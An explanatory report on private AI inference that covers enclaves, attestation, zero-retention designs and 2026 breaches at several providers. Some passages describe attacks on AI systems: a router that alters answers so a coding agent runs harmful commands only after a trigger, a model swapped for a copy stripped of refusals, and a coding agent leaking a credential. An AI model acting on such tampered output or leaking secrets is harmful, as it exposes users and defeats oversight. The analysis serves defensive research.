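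The main objection to closing production in this way is that it can destroy the evidence needed to investigate misuse or a malfunction. Suppose a bank's AI agent keeps making transfers after an employee has told it to stop. An engineer would want to see the instructions, the model's output and every action the agent took. If the server deletes each request and nobody can log in, this evidence may be gone before the bank reports the problem.

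Anthropic at first responded by keeping more data. Business customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Investigators can read stored conversations, but the conversations can also be stolen or demanded by a court. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* recounts that OpenAI was compelled to produce 20 million user chats in its lawsuit with the New York Times.

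A safety classifier, a program that judges whether a request is dangerous, could also check each request inside the sealed machine. Anthropic has suggested that the loader could refuse to run the model without the classifier's signature. This could block misuse without anyone reading the request. But classifiers make mistakes, and if the machine then deletes everything, the company can't examine what the classifier missed or wrongly blocked. Researchers who discover a new kind of attack also can't search old requests to see whether anyone has already used it.

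Leaving the records with the customer avoids some of these problems. The bank in the example would still have the agent's full history and a strong reason to study it. In September, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. 凤凰网 reports that the data stays in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys, and that automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, without manual review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic planned to make the arrangement generally available later in the autumn.

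This works much less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. A criminal who controls the records can delete them and has no reason to share them. OpenAI can still close the account after an alert, but it can't read the text to check whether the alert was right. OpenAI also wants to detect attackers who coordinate across accounts, but its announcement doesn't explain how the system would compare text held by different customers.

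Engineers may also be able to reproduce a fault by giving the same software the same input in an inspection environment. Someone must have saved the input, and even then a language model may answer differently the second time. An agent's behaviour also depends on the websites and files it used, which may have changed.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that privacy technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access to users' data. But the abstract for Tetali's talk at the computing association USENIX, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer, and that Private Safety Processing does not replace a company's own forensic records.

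For a business with a security team, that is a reasonable tradeoff. Individual users rarely keep such records, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. WhatsApp's exportable report is the closest consumer equivalent so far, but people have to switch it on before anything goes wrong. Alert counts also give auditors an incomplete measure of how often a model misbehaves across all customers, because they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the system already looks for.

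### Seven properties for comparing systems

Two academic designs from June 2026 are more open about their software. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for running language models on hardware that anyone can buy, and compares it with earlier designs on seven properties. These are its grades for the three companies and for OpenPcc itself:

| Property | What it requires | Apple | Google | Anthropic's design | OpenPcc |
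|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Only the machine running the model can read the request | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Data non-retention | The machine erases the request's data before the answer leaves | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reproducible builds | Outsiders can rebuild the software and get the same measurement | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| User anonymity | Nothing in the traffic links a request to a person | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
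| Remote attestation | The user can check the machine before sending anything | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separation of trust | The operator doesn't also vouch for the hardware | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-proprietary hardware | Others can run the system on hardware they can buy | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The properties are a useful checklist, but some of the grades are doubtful. Google gets a "Yes" for separation of trust, although the paper criticises Google for controlling both the service and its hardware root of trust. Google's "Yes" for attestation is also generous, because at launch its phones relied on an internal Google system to check the servers. Anthropic gets a "No" for attestation, even though the paper counts its design among those that provide it. Apple's grades apply to its own servers, not the newer ones in Google's data centres.

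None of the properties covers evidence, so a system could satisfy all of them and leave investigators with nothing. OpenPcc comes close to that in how it avoids retaining data. Before sending an answer, the machine wipes the prompt, the request's keys and the KV cache, which holds intermediate values that the model reuses as it writes. Wiping the cache matters because earlier researchers had reconstructed prompts from such caches.

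OpenPcc's prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The virtual machine's image has no SSH, shell, privileged account or package manager. Intel's attestation service signs a single statement covering both chips. The user's program sends a prompt only after checking the signature, the settings (including whether debugging is off) and whether the encryption key belongs to the attested machine.

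To measure how much the protections slowed the model, the researchers ran Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with and without them at 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. In the median case, users waited 6.73% longer for the first token (a word or part of one), and the model then produced tokens 3.78% more slowly. The worst delay was 28.9%, for the shortest prompt processed on its own. Collecting and checking an attestation took about two seconds, but a user's program can reuse the result until it expires.

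These slowdowns are small enough that speed is a weak reason not to protect a model of this size. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, which have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters and run on many chips at once.

The prototype's checks also have gaps. The user's program accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", although outdated firmware can have known flaws. The security analysis relies on altered application code failing the check, but the prototype's description lists a check on the hash of the virtual machine's firmware and none on the hash of the application.

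### AEGIS and the public log

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with a narrower problem. Many AI agents reach models through a router, an intermediary that passes requests to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic and handles the billing. The router can read everything. A dishonest operator could collect passwords from the requests, or change the model's answer so that a coding agent runs a harmful command or installs a fake software package. The operator could also make the changes only after a certain keyword or number of requests, so an auditor who sends a few test queries sees nothing wrong.

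The AEGIS system puts only the code that carries messages inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an AWS Nitro enclave. Accounts, scheduling and billing stay outside, where the operator can manage them without seeing the messages' text. The enclave's code also contains a fixed list of places it may send messages, so the operator can't redirect them to its own server.

For each release, the operator publishes a manifest that gives the source code, the build instructions and the expected measurement. Before trusting the release, the user's program makes three checks:

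- **Signature.** The operator must have signed the manifest. This stops someone else from publishing a release in the operator's name.
- **Inclusion.** The log has to prove that it contains this manifest. The user's program combines the manifest's hash with a few others from the log, and the result must equal the single hash that represents the whole log. A release made secretly for one user would fail.
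- **Consistency.** The user's program remembers the log's overall hash from its last visit. The log has to prove that its current list still contains everything that was there before, in the same order. If someone has deleted or altered an old entry, the proof fails.

The user or their coding agent then reviews the source code and rebuilds it. If the measurement matches the manifest, the program saves it as the only one it will accept. At the start of each session, the program checks that a genuine enclave has that measurement, that debug mode is off, and that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. If any check fails, the program sends nothing.

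This is stricter than Apple's rule, under which phones accept any logged release. A new version that secretly saved requests could pass all three log checks, but the user's program would still refuse it until someone had reviewed and rebuilt it. However, every security update must also be reviewed and rebuilt before the program will accept it.

The consistency check can't help on a first visit, because the program has no earlier hash to compare. Xie and colleagues also assume in their proofs that the log shows every user the same history, so in practice users would need to compare the histories they see or rely on independent witnesses.

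In the tests, all four kinds of attack succeeded against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. The researchers recorded the traffic passing through the operator's machine during a live request and found only encrypted data. On a separate test image connected to a local server, the relay added about six milliseconds per request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, which may reveal something about their contents.

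The part of AEGIS that handles readable text has only 851 lines of code, so a full review is realistic. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the security rules in the code and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging for users who can't read code, but a malicious author would try harder to hide a flaw than a researcher preparing a test. The researchers acknowledge that a review can't rule out such an author.

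AEGIS also relies on the AI company to be honest. The company still receives the request in readable form and could store it or change the answer. Extending the same checks to its servers would mean reviewing much more code, including the program that runs the model and the software for its AI chips. Xie and colleagues kept their enclave small because, they argued, no user could connect a large, frequently changing image to audited source code.

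## Phala, NEAR AI and Venice: when development settings and administrative routes reach production

The part of AEGIS that handles readable text is small enough to review in full. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three smaller companies that sell access to AI models, rely on much larger systems that the public can at least partly check, including servers that run the models. They offer services that they say prevent anyone at the company from reading customers' requests. During 2026, volunteers found development settings and unprotected administrative functions on servers already handling those requests, and intruders broke into two of the three companies.

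### Who checks the servers

These services mainly run open models, whose weights anyone can download, so an auditor can examine most of the system without learning a trade secret. In the usual arrangement, as Miller describes it, the customer's program sends an encrypted prompt to a confidential virtual machine, where a proxy decrypts it and passes it to the model server, the program that runs the model on a graphics processor. The source code is public, and public logs keep old attestations, so an auditor can check months later what ran on a particular day.

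Phala and NEAR AI both build on dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in TEEs. Venice sells access to many models. For its encrypted service, it forwards requests to machines that Phala or NEAR AI runs. Venice shouldn't see the readable text, but it handles everything that travels outside the encryption.

Phala says on its product page *Private Inference* that no intermediary on the host handles readable text and that every response comes with a signed receipt. NEAR AI says its TEE prevents access from outside, including by the company itself.

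Most of the people who test these promises are volunteers. Miller runs a public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, whose software requests attestations from several providers every day and publishes the results. Juraj Bednar, who founded a hackerspace in Slovakia, wrote a program that encrypts requests to Venice and then audited the servers it connects to. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI server image since July 2026, dozens in all. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of dstack by the firm zkSecurity, and no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it.

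### Stage 0 and Stage 1

A valid attestation can describe a machine that its operator is free to log in to. The registry therefore also gives each service a stage, which reflects whether the operator can still enter or quietly change the system. To reach Stage 1, a service has to pass a checklist. Among other things, outsiders must be able to reproduce the measurement of its code, changes must leave a public record, users must get notice of upgrades, and there must be no backdoors or debugging routes. These were the ratings in May 2026:

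| Service | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with a strict client program | Stage 1 | A public blockchain records each change of configuration, and the client refuses a changed server until someone has reviewed it |
| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | The settings that the operator controls don't affect the path a prompt takes |
| Phala's models, through the RedPill service | Stage 0 | The servers run development images that allow the operator to log in |
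| Chutes' models, through RedPill | Stage 0 | The attestation contains too little evidence about the software and the graphics processor |
| Venice | Stage 0 to 1 for the servers, Stage 0 for its instructions to AI agents | The servers' rating depends on which company runs them, and the instructions omit the standard checks |

People assign these ratings because software can check only part of the list. The daily program tests, for example, whether an attestation is fresh, whether it covers the encryption key, and whether the graphics processor is genuine. It can't determine who controls upgrades or whether outsiders can rebuild the code. The two methods sometimes give conflicting results. In one daily snapshot, every NEAR AI and Tinfoil model failed at least one automatic check, although both services had a Stage 1 rating. The only model that passed every check was one of Venice's.

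NEAR AI's rating also depended on the customer's software. Its gateway, which forwards requests to the model servers, had a setting for a list of approved software, but it was blank, so the gateway would accept any genuine, up-to-date confidential virtual machine, whatever program it ran. A strict client closes this gap by requiring an exact configuration. On 5 May, such a client also detected that NEAR AI's service had answered with Qwen3.5-122B, without notice, when the customer had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1. A customer whose software made no such check would probably not have noticed.

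### Phala's development images

dstack has a production version, which disables logins and has no SSH server, and a development version, which includes an SSH server and debugging tools. According to the registry, every model under Phala's own name on RedPill was running on the development version on 5 May. A start-up script on these servers took an SSH key from the operator and gave anyone who held it full control of the machine.

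Anyone who read the attestation closely could see this, because the measurement covered both the image and the script. Phala's customers could have refused the development images, as data owners can by setting a rule in Confidential Space, but they would have had no Phala model to use on RedPill. According to the registry, no check on the customer's side could close the gap. Phala could have closed it by switching to the production image, without changing anything else in the configuration.

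Separately, Phala's public checking tool read signed statements from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying the signatures, so it could have accepted forged statements.

In June, a fault in Phala's cloud management interface gave an attacker another way to modify other customers' confidential virtual machines, which were supposed to be sealed (*Post-Mortem*, 2026). According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker installed a malicious start-up script that may have read customers' secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala fixed the fault, reversed the changes, and advised the affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

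Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned about management interfaces of this kind. Since Phala's measurements cover start-up scripts, the altered machines should have reported different values. Checking those values before sending a machine new data would protect that data, but not secrets already on the machine when the script ran.

**August.** Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined the Phala gateway that decrypts requests from Venice's customers. The gateway passes the readable text over an encrypted connection to a router and then to a machine with a graphics processor. He confirmed that the gateway checks the next machine's attestation, but he also found several weaknesses:

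- The gateway ran a development image. The operator could have added an SSH key with full control, and the attestation did not show whether anyone had done so.
- It built its program each time it started, partly from files it had kept from earlier builds, so the measurement did not identify the exact program that ran.
- Its settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
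- On Venice's route, it recorded the result of the check on the next machine but did not stop the request if the check failed.
- The measurements covered neither the software that serves the model nor the model's weights.

The first weakness resembles the unmeasured settings that Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp. An auditor could see that the machine would accept a key, but the evidence would have been the same whether or not the server had an extra login. Bednar still considered the service's claims substantially better supported than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs.

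In November, Phala published incident reports on a breach of its service. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. He adds, citing Phala's detailed report, that the attacker also had to get into the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode.

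Miller attributes the breach to the bypass mode and the dashboard, not to the SSH login that his registry had reported in May. The volunteers had therefore not found the exact vulnerability used in the breach. They had twice found Phala running development versions in production, before someone gained access through a third development setting.

Phala immediately lost most of its traffic as a result. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers, had sent it about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after 11 November.

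### NEAR AI's missing password

NEAR AI's model servers use SGLang, an open-source program. Its administrative routes are server addresses that accept commands from the operator, such as loading new weights. One of these commands can also make the server run new code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password. NEAR AI never set one, and relied on its own proxy to keep outside requests from reaching these routes.

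Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a flaw in the proxy to reach an administrative route and ran malicious code on the server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker moved from there into the company's other infrastructure and reached several kinds of data:

- On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.
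- The attacker downloaded names, email addresses and some account balances for about 100 users of Private Chat, a service that NEAR AI had already deprecated.
- The attacker obtained the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE.
- Logs exposed the access keys of two business customers.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had read stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It revoked all administrative credentials, took Private Chat offline, fixed the vulnerability on every model server and reported it to SGLang's developers.

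The company had said that its TEE prevented outside access. Its incident report is more careful, describing confidential computing as protection from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software inside the TEE. The attestation would have been of little help during the attack, because the server had started with the approved software and the attacker took it over afterwards. The Stage 1 rating has the same limit, because it concerns what NEAR AI itself can do, and a service that gives its operator no access can still have a flaw that lets an outsider in.

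The volunteers at teemoon came close to preventing this. In August, their reviews noted that SGLang's administrative routes required no password. In September, they added that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside requests to those routes. But they did not notice that one of the routes could run code or that the proxy had a flaw, and the attacker used both. On its page about the incident, teemoon acknowledges that its audits missed them.

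NEAR AI's configuration was in a public repository, so an attacker could have learned about the missing password the same way teemoon did. The incident report doesn't say how the attacker found it. Keeping the configuration private might have delayed an attack, but it would also have kept teemoon from seeing the problem. Teemoon's first warning came in August, which gave NEAR AI about three months to set a password before the attack.

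### The key that Venice could replace

In November, KTibow, a security researcher who traces which companies run the models that others resell, reported a flaw in Venice's encryption. To receive an encrypted answer, a customer's program has to tell the protected server which key to encrypt it with. In Venice's format, the program sends this key as a label outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrites the label every time.

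An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could use this to read the answers:

1. The customer's program encrypts a question for the protected server and attaches the customer's public key.
2. Venice's server replaces that key with one whose private half the insider holds.
3. The protected server answers the question and encrypts the answer with the key it received.
4. The insider decrypts and reads the answer, encrypts it again with the customer's real key and passes it on.

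The customer would receive a normal answer, and the protected server's attestation would remain valid throughout because its software was working as intended. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat the earlier conversation, exposing the customer's questions too. The customer's program could prevent the swap by putting its key inside the encrypted part of the request.

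Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed this flaw. Bednar wrote in his August article that Venice's infrastructure had access only to encrypted text. That is accurate as long as Venice passes on what it receives unchanged, but the flaw concerns what happens if Venice alters it. None of the reports shows that anyone at Venice made such changes.

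### Unpaid reviewers and unanswered findings

Public evidence let outsiders identify a development image at Phala six months before the company reported its breach, and a missing password at NEAR AI about three months before the attack. Outsiders could not have done this at Google, which published only hashes of its server programs at launch. These cases suggest that open code and attestations are useful even when nobody is paid to study them.

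However, publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Phala's images were on the public registry in May, and Bednar found another development image at its gateway three months later. Meta had commissioned the WhatsApp audits and responded to what the auditors found, but a volunteer who posts a review has no such arrangement unless the provider offers one.

Volunteers also have less reason to pursue a suspicion fully. An unprotected route behind a proxy may be harmless, and proving otherwise could take days of work on the proxy. Apple's bounty rewards such persistence, but a reviewer at teemoon would have earned nothing extra. Testing an attack safely is also expensive, because a faithful copy of one of these servers needs data-centre hardware, while Apple's virtual copy runs on an ordinary Mac.

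All four reviews of Venice looked at the same code and made the same omission, so several reviews may provide less assurance than one would expect. Paying reviewers would not necessarily have solved that problem, since even the two firms that Meta hired for WhatsApp produced different lists of flaws. A bounty has the advantage of attracting people with other starting points. KTibow found the Venice flaw while investigating resellers.

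As a modest remedy, providers could pay for findings, respond to each one publicly by a fixed date, and say which ones they have decided not to fix. Customers could then tell whether a service has fixed its faults or volunteers have only listed them.

### Two million planted secrets

The problems at Phala and NEAR AI came to light during a wider series of leaks among companies that run AI models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published by the security firm Dragos on 19 November, describes a test that needed no access to any provider's code or servers. HD Moore and his colleagues sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake secrets and waited to see whether anyone used the secrets.

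*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers put a unique secret in each prompt, such as a web address, an SSH password, a reference to a private code repository, or an access key to an empty AWS account. They sent each secret to only one provider and never reused it. They also controlled whatever the secret unlocked. If someone later tried the AWS key, the researchers could tell which request that person had read.

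Planting a secret key in a prompt partly overcomes a limit of black-box testing, because a thief who tries to use the key may reveal that a copy of the request was stored. An unused key is inconclusive, because it might mean that nobody kept the prompt, or that someone kept it and never tried the key.

*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net, summarises what Dragos found:

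| What happened | Evidence from the planted secrets |
|---|---|
| Intruders stole prompts from at least three providers | At one, they took every request that the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tested some of the keys within hours |
| Sellers on a resale marketplace read customers' prompts | Sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers |
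| A Chinese AI lab collected web addresses from prompts | Its system extracted them from more than half of the prompts sent to its model, including about two-thirds of those marked as private |

All three breached providers learned of the intrusions from the researchers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (Faisal, 2026). At two of the providers, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. An intruder on the server can copy a request before the provider deletes it.

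On 24 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its own security monitoring, rather than an intruder, had extracted web addresses from requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them, even where the customer had chosen zero data retention. It turned this off for the affected routes and deleted the stored addresses. MiniMax said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

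Together AI, another provider, reported a simpler failure. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* says an AI coding agent published one of the company's credentials in a public code repository. An outsider used the credential to download samples of customers' prompts, then tried to use the secrets they contained. The credential could not have exposed the samples if the company had not stored them.

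In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, notified customers who might be affected, and promised to run similar tests continuously. It is also checking whether providers secretly forward requests to other companies, and will require evidence before it restores an endpoint's status.

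OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but Miller writes that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala runs only TEE-based services. Such providers together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three. But three is a very small sample, and we can infer little about services that use their protection properly from one company that left its own in bypass mode.

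Planted secrets also can't detect every kind of tampering. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced one of the provider's models with a copy altered to stop refusing dangerous requests. The copy did as well as the original on tests of ability, but on one set of 100 harmful prompts it refused 1, while the original refused 98. Prime Intellect found no evidence that prompts had left its servers, so a planted secret would probably have remained unused. A measurement of the weights would have changed, but the attestation at the Phala gateway that Bednar examined did not cover them.

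## What a valid attestation leaves unproved: hardware attacks, six audited services and formal proofs

The intruders at Phala and NEAR AI got in through software and settings, and neither company blamed its processors. But attestation also depends on a chip's signing key never leaving the chip. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such a key with equipment costing less than $1,000.

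### Signing keys from ordinary servers

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment and think a hobbyist could do the same.

Researchers extracted the key that SGX and TDX attestations both depend on from an Intel server. The server had all its security updates, and Intel's status for it was `UpToDate`, the highest level of trust. With this key, the researchers could sign a report with any contents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that they forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest level.

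On AMD's newer servers, they extracted a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to hide the encrypted memory from the host. This result is narrower because it exposes one program's secret and doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestations.

Once they could forge Intel's reports, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to break NVIDIA's graphics processors. This let them run a chat program for a language model with no TEE and still pass NVIDIA's check. The program used dstack, the framework that Phala and NEAR AI build on.

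Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on systems with the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025). In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described an attack on an AMD processor that needs no physical access.

| Attack | Protection attacked | What the researchers obtained | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key for forging attestations, in under 45 minutes | Yes |
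| Battering RAM (2025) | TEEs with DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation key, and a program's key on AMD | Yes |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | The secret seed behind the chip's attestation key | No |

TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer, and three according to a press report that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The press report adds that the attacker must also take over the core of the host's operating system. That is an obstacle for an intruder, but a company that runs its own servers already controls that software.

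These results also contradict a common description of TEEs. Chuang and colleagues worked out secrets from patterns in the encrypted data, without needing the encryption key. Yet *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, because no software can read the key.

### The altered server that passes every check

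In the first section's example, the chatbot company could not disguise its altered server, because the hardware reported the measurement `b83e06` instead of the approved `4f9a27`. With an extracted Intel key, the company could run the altered program on an unprotected machine and forge the report. The report would contain the random number from the user's phone, the measurement `4f9a27`, a statement that debug mode is off, and an encryption key that the company holds. The phone would accept the signature as coming from a genuine Intel processor, find the measurement in the public log, and encrypt the user's message for the altered server.

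The auditor's work would not help this user. Even if the auditor had read every line of version 12 and rebuilt it perfectly, the forged report would refer to that version while a different one ran.

If the app accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor, the company can buy one and extract its key in a laboratory instead of tampering with a production server. Guards at the data centre therefore protect users only if the app also checks that the processor belongs there.

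### Attacks that the vendors exclude

After the disclosure, Intel (2025) confirmed that the research extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but said such physical attacks remained out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates.

Intel also told the researchers that it can't repair its current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way these processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Avoiding this would require a different encryption engine inside the chip.

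Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did vary the result, but Intel had to change the design so that servers could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. AI services can't easily return to the older design, because even a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes up about 1.2 GB at two bytes per parameter.

Vendors can fairly say that they never promised to stop an attacker who attaches a device to the memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but that word is a stretch for a $1,000 attack that uses second-hand parts. The larger problem, which Chuang and colleagues identify, is that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator.

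The attack on AMD's Milan processors can't be excluded on the same grounds, because it uses only software. It might also defeat the check that WhatsApp's app uses to reject old firmware, because someone with the seed could presumably derive the attestation key for a newer firmware version than the one the chip is running. A cautious verifier could refuse all Milan processors, which would mean retiring working servers.

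### Who controls the building

Installing such a device unnoticed at a large cloud provider would be difficult. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical controls at Google's data centres, and expects that an attack would involve enough people to leave traces or produce a whistleblower. These safeguards protect well against thieves and lone employees, but much less well against the provider itself, which employs the guards.

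It therefore matters whether the company that users want protection from also controls the building. When Apple's requests are processed in Google Cloud, Apple controls the software and Google controls the building. Meta runs WhatsApp's private AI service on its own servers and also decides which processors go on the approved list in Cloudflare's log.

An ordinary attestation doesn't reveal any of this. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that it certifies what code is running but not where. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, as saying "We don't know where the hardware is."

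Cloud providers differ in how much they prove about location:

- Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. The Ritual engineer can start the same file on an Intel machine in a basement, and its attestation looks just like one from Google's data centre. Confidential Space is better in this respect, because Google signs the token.
- Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate showing that a machine runs in its cloud, but outsiders can't connect the attestation to the published source code of the layer beneath the customer's system.
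- Only AWS can sign a Nitro attestation, so the signature identifies the operator. The Ritual engineer warns that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's TEEs do, and offers no protection from an AWS insider with physical access.

Intel has proposed a more general solution, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. A data-centre operator signs a statement that a particular processor is in its inventory, and the verifier compares that processor's identifier with the one in the attestation. A second design, Data Center Execution Assurance, also checks the software that runs the physical machine, but it is harder to install. Either design would make the chatbot company's laboratory processor useless unless the operator had endorsed it.

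Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that such a proof reflects a single point in time. A dishonest operator could endorse a processor and then take it out of the building, and the proof would remain valid until it expired or somebody updated the inventory.

An attacker can also direct a customer to the wrong machine without extracting a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a way to divert a connection so that the customer verified a legitimate server but encrypted data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

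Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against the user. After TEE.fail, a provider with physical access may not need the chip maker's help. A government might also compel both companies to cooperate. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, in which case a secret order could demand them, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

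### Six services whose checks could pass wrongly

Even if the chip and its location are genuine, a customer's program can check too little. Daniel Kang's research group examined this problem in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, an audit of six TEE-based systems for running AI models. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that the audit found nine recurring classes of failure and gives three examples.

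In the first, verification could succeed even though the model running wasn't the one the user had approved. This can happen when the measurement leaves out the weights, as it did at Phala's gateway. Suppose a hospital approves a large model after testing it on difficult cases, and the provider substitutes a smaller one that costs less to run. The measurement would still match, but the hospital's test results would no longer apply.

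The second example is unchecked generation settings, which control, for instance, how much randomness goes into the choice of each word or how long the answer may be. A provider could keep the approved weights and still change the answers by changing these settings. An auditor who tested the model with little randomness might see a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, while users with another setting see it far more often.

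The third is a lack of evidence that the processor and the graphics processor took part in the same request. Each chip can supply a genuine attestation while the work happens elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues exploited a similar separation by using an NVIDIA attestation from another computer.

The audit shows that a successful check would not have ruled out cheating by the six operators, though Kang doesn't accuse them of it. This matters most when an operator has a financial reason to cheat. Some of the remedies are fairly simple in principle. A protected server could hash the weights as it loads them, then sign each answer together with that hash and the settings it used. The customer's program would also have to compare those values with the approved ones, as the strict client did when NEAR AI's service answered with Qwen instead of DeepSeek.

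### What Confine proves

Such a check can establish which program, model and settings produced an answer. The approved program could still keep a copy of the prompt, and reviewers can't try every input to rule that out. In December 2026, Kang's group presented Confine, a project that addresses this with formal verification. The researchers describe a program mathematically, state a property it should have, and prove that the property holds in every case the description covers.

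Confine consists of two separate designs. One of them, Verity, is a service built for verification that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Kang's group proved that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. The group also verified how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

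The first property excludes a kind of leak that ordinary memory checks can miss. Suppose Alice asks about her medical records, and the server then assigns the memory that held her KV cache to Bob's request. If the program reads some of Alice's leftover values, they could affect Bob's answer, even though the program only reads memory it is allowed to use.

One way to write the requirement is to let r be Bob's request, w the model's weights, and m and m′ any two possible sets of leftover values:

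answer(r, w, m) = answer(r, w, m′)

If this holds for every m and m′, Bob's answer can't reveal anything about Alice's request through the leftover memory. The proof applies to all cases, whereas testing could compare only a few. Kang's description covers only successful answers, so an auditor should check separately what happens when a request fails. Error messages were a weak point at both WhatsApp and Phala.

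Bastion, the second design, starts with existing software. llama2.c is a small open-source program for running Llama 2 models, and the group left it unmodified. Together with the company Intrinsic Technologies, it proved two limits on the compiled program:

- It can't create, modify or delete files.
- It can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another designated program.

The proof covers the compiled program, which is also what a TEE measures, so an auditor could connect the proof to a live server by comparing hashes, without trusting the compiler or reproducing the build. The proven limits also hold for any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B format. Husain and Nguyen warned that weights can produce behaviour that isn't visible in the program's code, but no weights in that format could make this program save a prompt to a file.

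Bastion doesn't prove that the model's answers are correct. It also can't prevent the program at the other end of the pipe from keeping what it receives, which is why that program needs its own inspection.

### The assumptions, and the distance to a production service

A proof applies to the real program only if the mathematical description is accurate. For Bastion, that description presumably includes how the operating system handles files and pipes. Confine also relies on the TEE to identify the running software and protect its encryption key, and on the client to check both before sending anything. An operator with a stolen attestation key could report the hash of the proved program while running another one.

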